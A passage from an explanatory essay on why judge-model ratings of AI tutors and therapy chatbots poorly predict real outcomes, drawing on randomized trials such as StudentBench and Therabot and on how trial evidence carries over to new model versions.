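A judge's scores on test dialogues would have shown whether Khanmigo's replies were excellent, but not how seldom most students wrote to it after making a mistake.

The university trial, reported by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (2026), followed 2,379 students and 30 instructors and found harm. Besides the lower grades, participation in the course's online learning system fell by 0.90 SD. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have drawn students away from existing learning activities. The estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Grades can also include credit for taking part, so some of the drop might reflect missed activities rather than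 lost knowledge.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the opposite, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59 SD. It relied mostly on pen-and-paper exams, where students couldn't use AI. The instructors also designed the AI tools for their own classes. Either difference could help explain why the result differs from Liu and colleagues', but the two trials alone aren't enough to determine which matters more.

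A trial that keeps the chatbot the same and changes how people use it gives clearer evidence. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, gave econometrics students at a Chilean university a chatbot built for their course. Encouraging them to use it before the midterm did not improve their results, but guidance on how to use it improved their final exam results. A regression test of the chatbot would have returned the same scores before both exams. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, likewise found that the value of AI help in mathematics practice depended on how the exercises made students deal with their mistakes, although the gains were only marginally significant.

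The answer can also depend on which outcome the researchers choose. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without AI, and the gain lasted at least a week. The quality of their unaided essays changed little. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it, a harm that a developer measuring only success during the conversation would have missed. A version that gave only tutor-like guidance avoided this harm.

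Human supervision can also change the result. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM drafted and revised any they wouldn't have sent themselves. Students with this support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. This is encouraging for supervised tutoring, but it doesn't show what would happen without the supervisors.

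### Ratings of teaching and what students learned

None of the trials described here compared fluency scores with outcomes. The closest, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), compared ratings of teaching with how much people learned. It gave 2,383 people an hour of preparation for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Most worked with one of 13 AI tutors, while others had a human tutor on a video call or watched unrelated videos. Everyone took a test before and after.

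Northcutt and colleagues had expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. They also used a program to search the transcripts for six signs of good teaching, such as asking the student to explain an answer. The transcript score below is the share of sessions in which a sign appeared, averaged over the six signs.

| Tutor | Transcript score | Gain in test score (points) |
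|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest reasoning setting | 87% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |
| No tutoring | | 7.8 |

Across the 12 AI tutors that taught both parts of the test, the rank correlation between transcript score and learning gain was about −0.01. The experts' ratings clearly separated most pairs of tutors, but learning gains did not differ significantly among them (p = 0.755).

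Good teaching could still matter despite this result. Each AI tutor's gain is uncertain by about 2 or 3 points either way, which could hide real differences between tutors and keeps the gains from correlating strongly with any score. The program's rules were also crude and favoured longer sessions and wordier tutors. They suited typed chat better than speech, which may explain the human tutors' low score. Still, a developer who chose a tutor by its transcript score would have had no evidence that students would learn more from it.

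Reply time may affect students, but a judge that reads only the text can't tell a fast tutor from a slow one. The typical wait ranged from 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini to 31 seconds for GPT-5.5 Pro. In mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These associations don't show that faster replies caused the gains, and across the 12 tutors average reply time had no relation to average gain.

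Students with AI tutors gained about 6 points more than those who watched videos. But no group simply practised alone, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the conversation and how much from the exercises. The main analysis left out 186 sessions with too little participation, though restoring nearly all of them barely changed the comparison with human tutors. The students were also paid $50 each, and an hour of paid tutoring avoids the main problem in Tennessee, where students had to decide for themselves to ask for help.

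### Mental health

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that experts had trained to provide therapy. The trial recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half got Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

After four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting-list group. The difference was 3.5 points, but without a comparison group the researchers might have credited the chatbot with all 6.1. Anxiety and concerns related to eating disorders also improved more with Therabot, and the benefits were still visible at eight weeks.

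A waiting list is a weak comparison because some of Therabot's advantage over it may have come from participants expecting to improve or having something to do each day. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist or a simpler app. Participants reported their own symptoms. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when they saw a risk, so the results apply to a supervised chatbot. About 100 users over four weeks are too few to rule out rare but serious harms.

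Ratings of a chatbot's manner are also a poor guide to its clinical competence. *MentalHospital* (2026) had 12 language models, 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees conduct simulated psychiatric interviews. The best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, compared with 1.22 for the experts. But on five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. Although the interviews were simulated, they show that a caring tone can accompany weaker clinical work. A model judge might not notice such weaknesses, since the earlier study of counselling dialogues found that model judges matched experts poorly on whether a therapist had followed the method.

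### Trials take longer than models last

By the time a trial has finished, the product may have changed:

| Trial | Length | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Nine weeks, including staggered starts | Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro after six weeks |
| Tennessee | Two school years | From 29 January 2026, Khanmigo opened by default |
| *StudentBench* | Two months | New models joined as they became available |

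The Sierra Leone result is therefore an average over two models. The researchers allowed the update because real classrooms would get it too. That makes the trial good evidence about Gemini as schools used it that autumn, but not about either model alone. Bean and colleagues kept their models fixed, but they finished collecting data in October 2024 and their paper didn't come out until February 2026.

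*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes speeding up evaluation with small randomised trials run by practitioners, and uses them to compare an AI tutor for school science with ordinary revision. Tests with people can also be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, and collected the data in eight weeks. Staff time and the doctors' work would add to the cost, but a company that releases a medical chatbot to millions of people can afford it.

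A trial cannot replace the weekly regression test, because it would need too many people to detect a small drop. Suppose 75% of the city's claimants request a review by the deadline when offered the old version of the chatbot, and 73% do when offered the new one. A trial would need about 7,500 people per group to detect that difference, even if everyone used the chatbot.

### What carries over to a new version

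A trial's results don't all go out of date at the same rate:

| Evidence from a trial | When it applies to a new version |
|---|---|
| What users ask, leave out and misunderstand | While the users and the purpose stay much the same |
| How often people use the chatbot | Until the interface, the setting or the guidance changes |
| How people manage without it | Until the alternatives change, for example if the city closes its telephone line |
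| The size of the benefit | Only if the new version behaves similarly where it matters, and even then with less confidence |
| The absence of a serious harm | Hardly at all after a change of model, since a new model can fail in new ways |

Between trials, a judge is most useful for the first row. Bean and colleagues found 16 conversations in which the user's first message left out something important. A developer with transcripts like these can give the same messages to each new version and have a judge check whether the reply asks for the missing information. The question is narrow and the answer is visible in the reply, so doctors can label a sample of replies to see whether the judge gets it right.

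A judge can also check whether a new version still behaves like the one in the trial. In Sierra Leone, a smaller Gemini model classified 76.4% of the tutor's messages as guiding questions and 2.1% as direct solutions. If a later version gave direct solutions in 20% of its messages, the developer could no longer rely on the trial's result, even if fluency, sensibleness and specificity had all improved.

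A share that stayed at 2% would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that students would still gain 0.26 SD. Students shared tablets, so the researchers couldn't link the transcripts to individual test results, and nobody knows whether the guiding questions caused the gain. The researchers plan to make that link in later trials. If they find that certain kinds of reply lead to more learning, a judge that counts those replies will be much more useful.

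Until then, a developer could use the judge to check every release, run a short test with real users when the underlying model changes, and repeat the outcome trial when the chatbot gets a new purpose, a new group of users or less human supervision. In the short test for the benefits chatbot, 300 recent claimants might use the new version and then write down their deadline. Within a week, the city could compare their answers with the dates on their letters.
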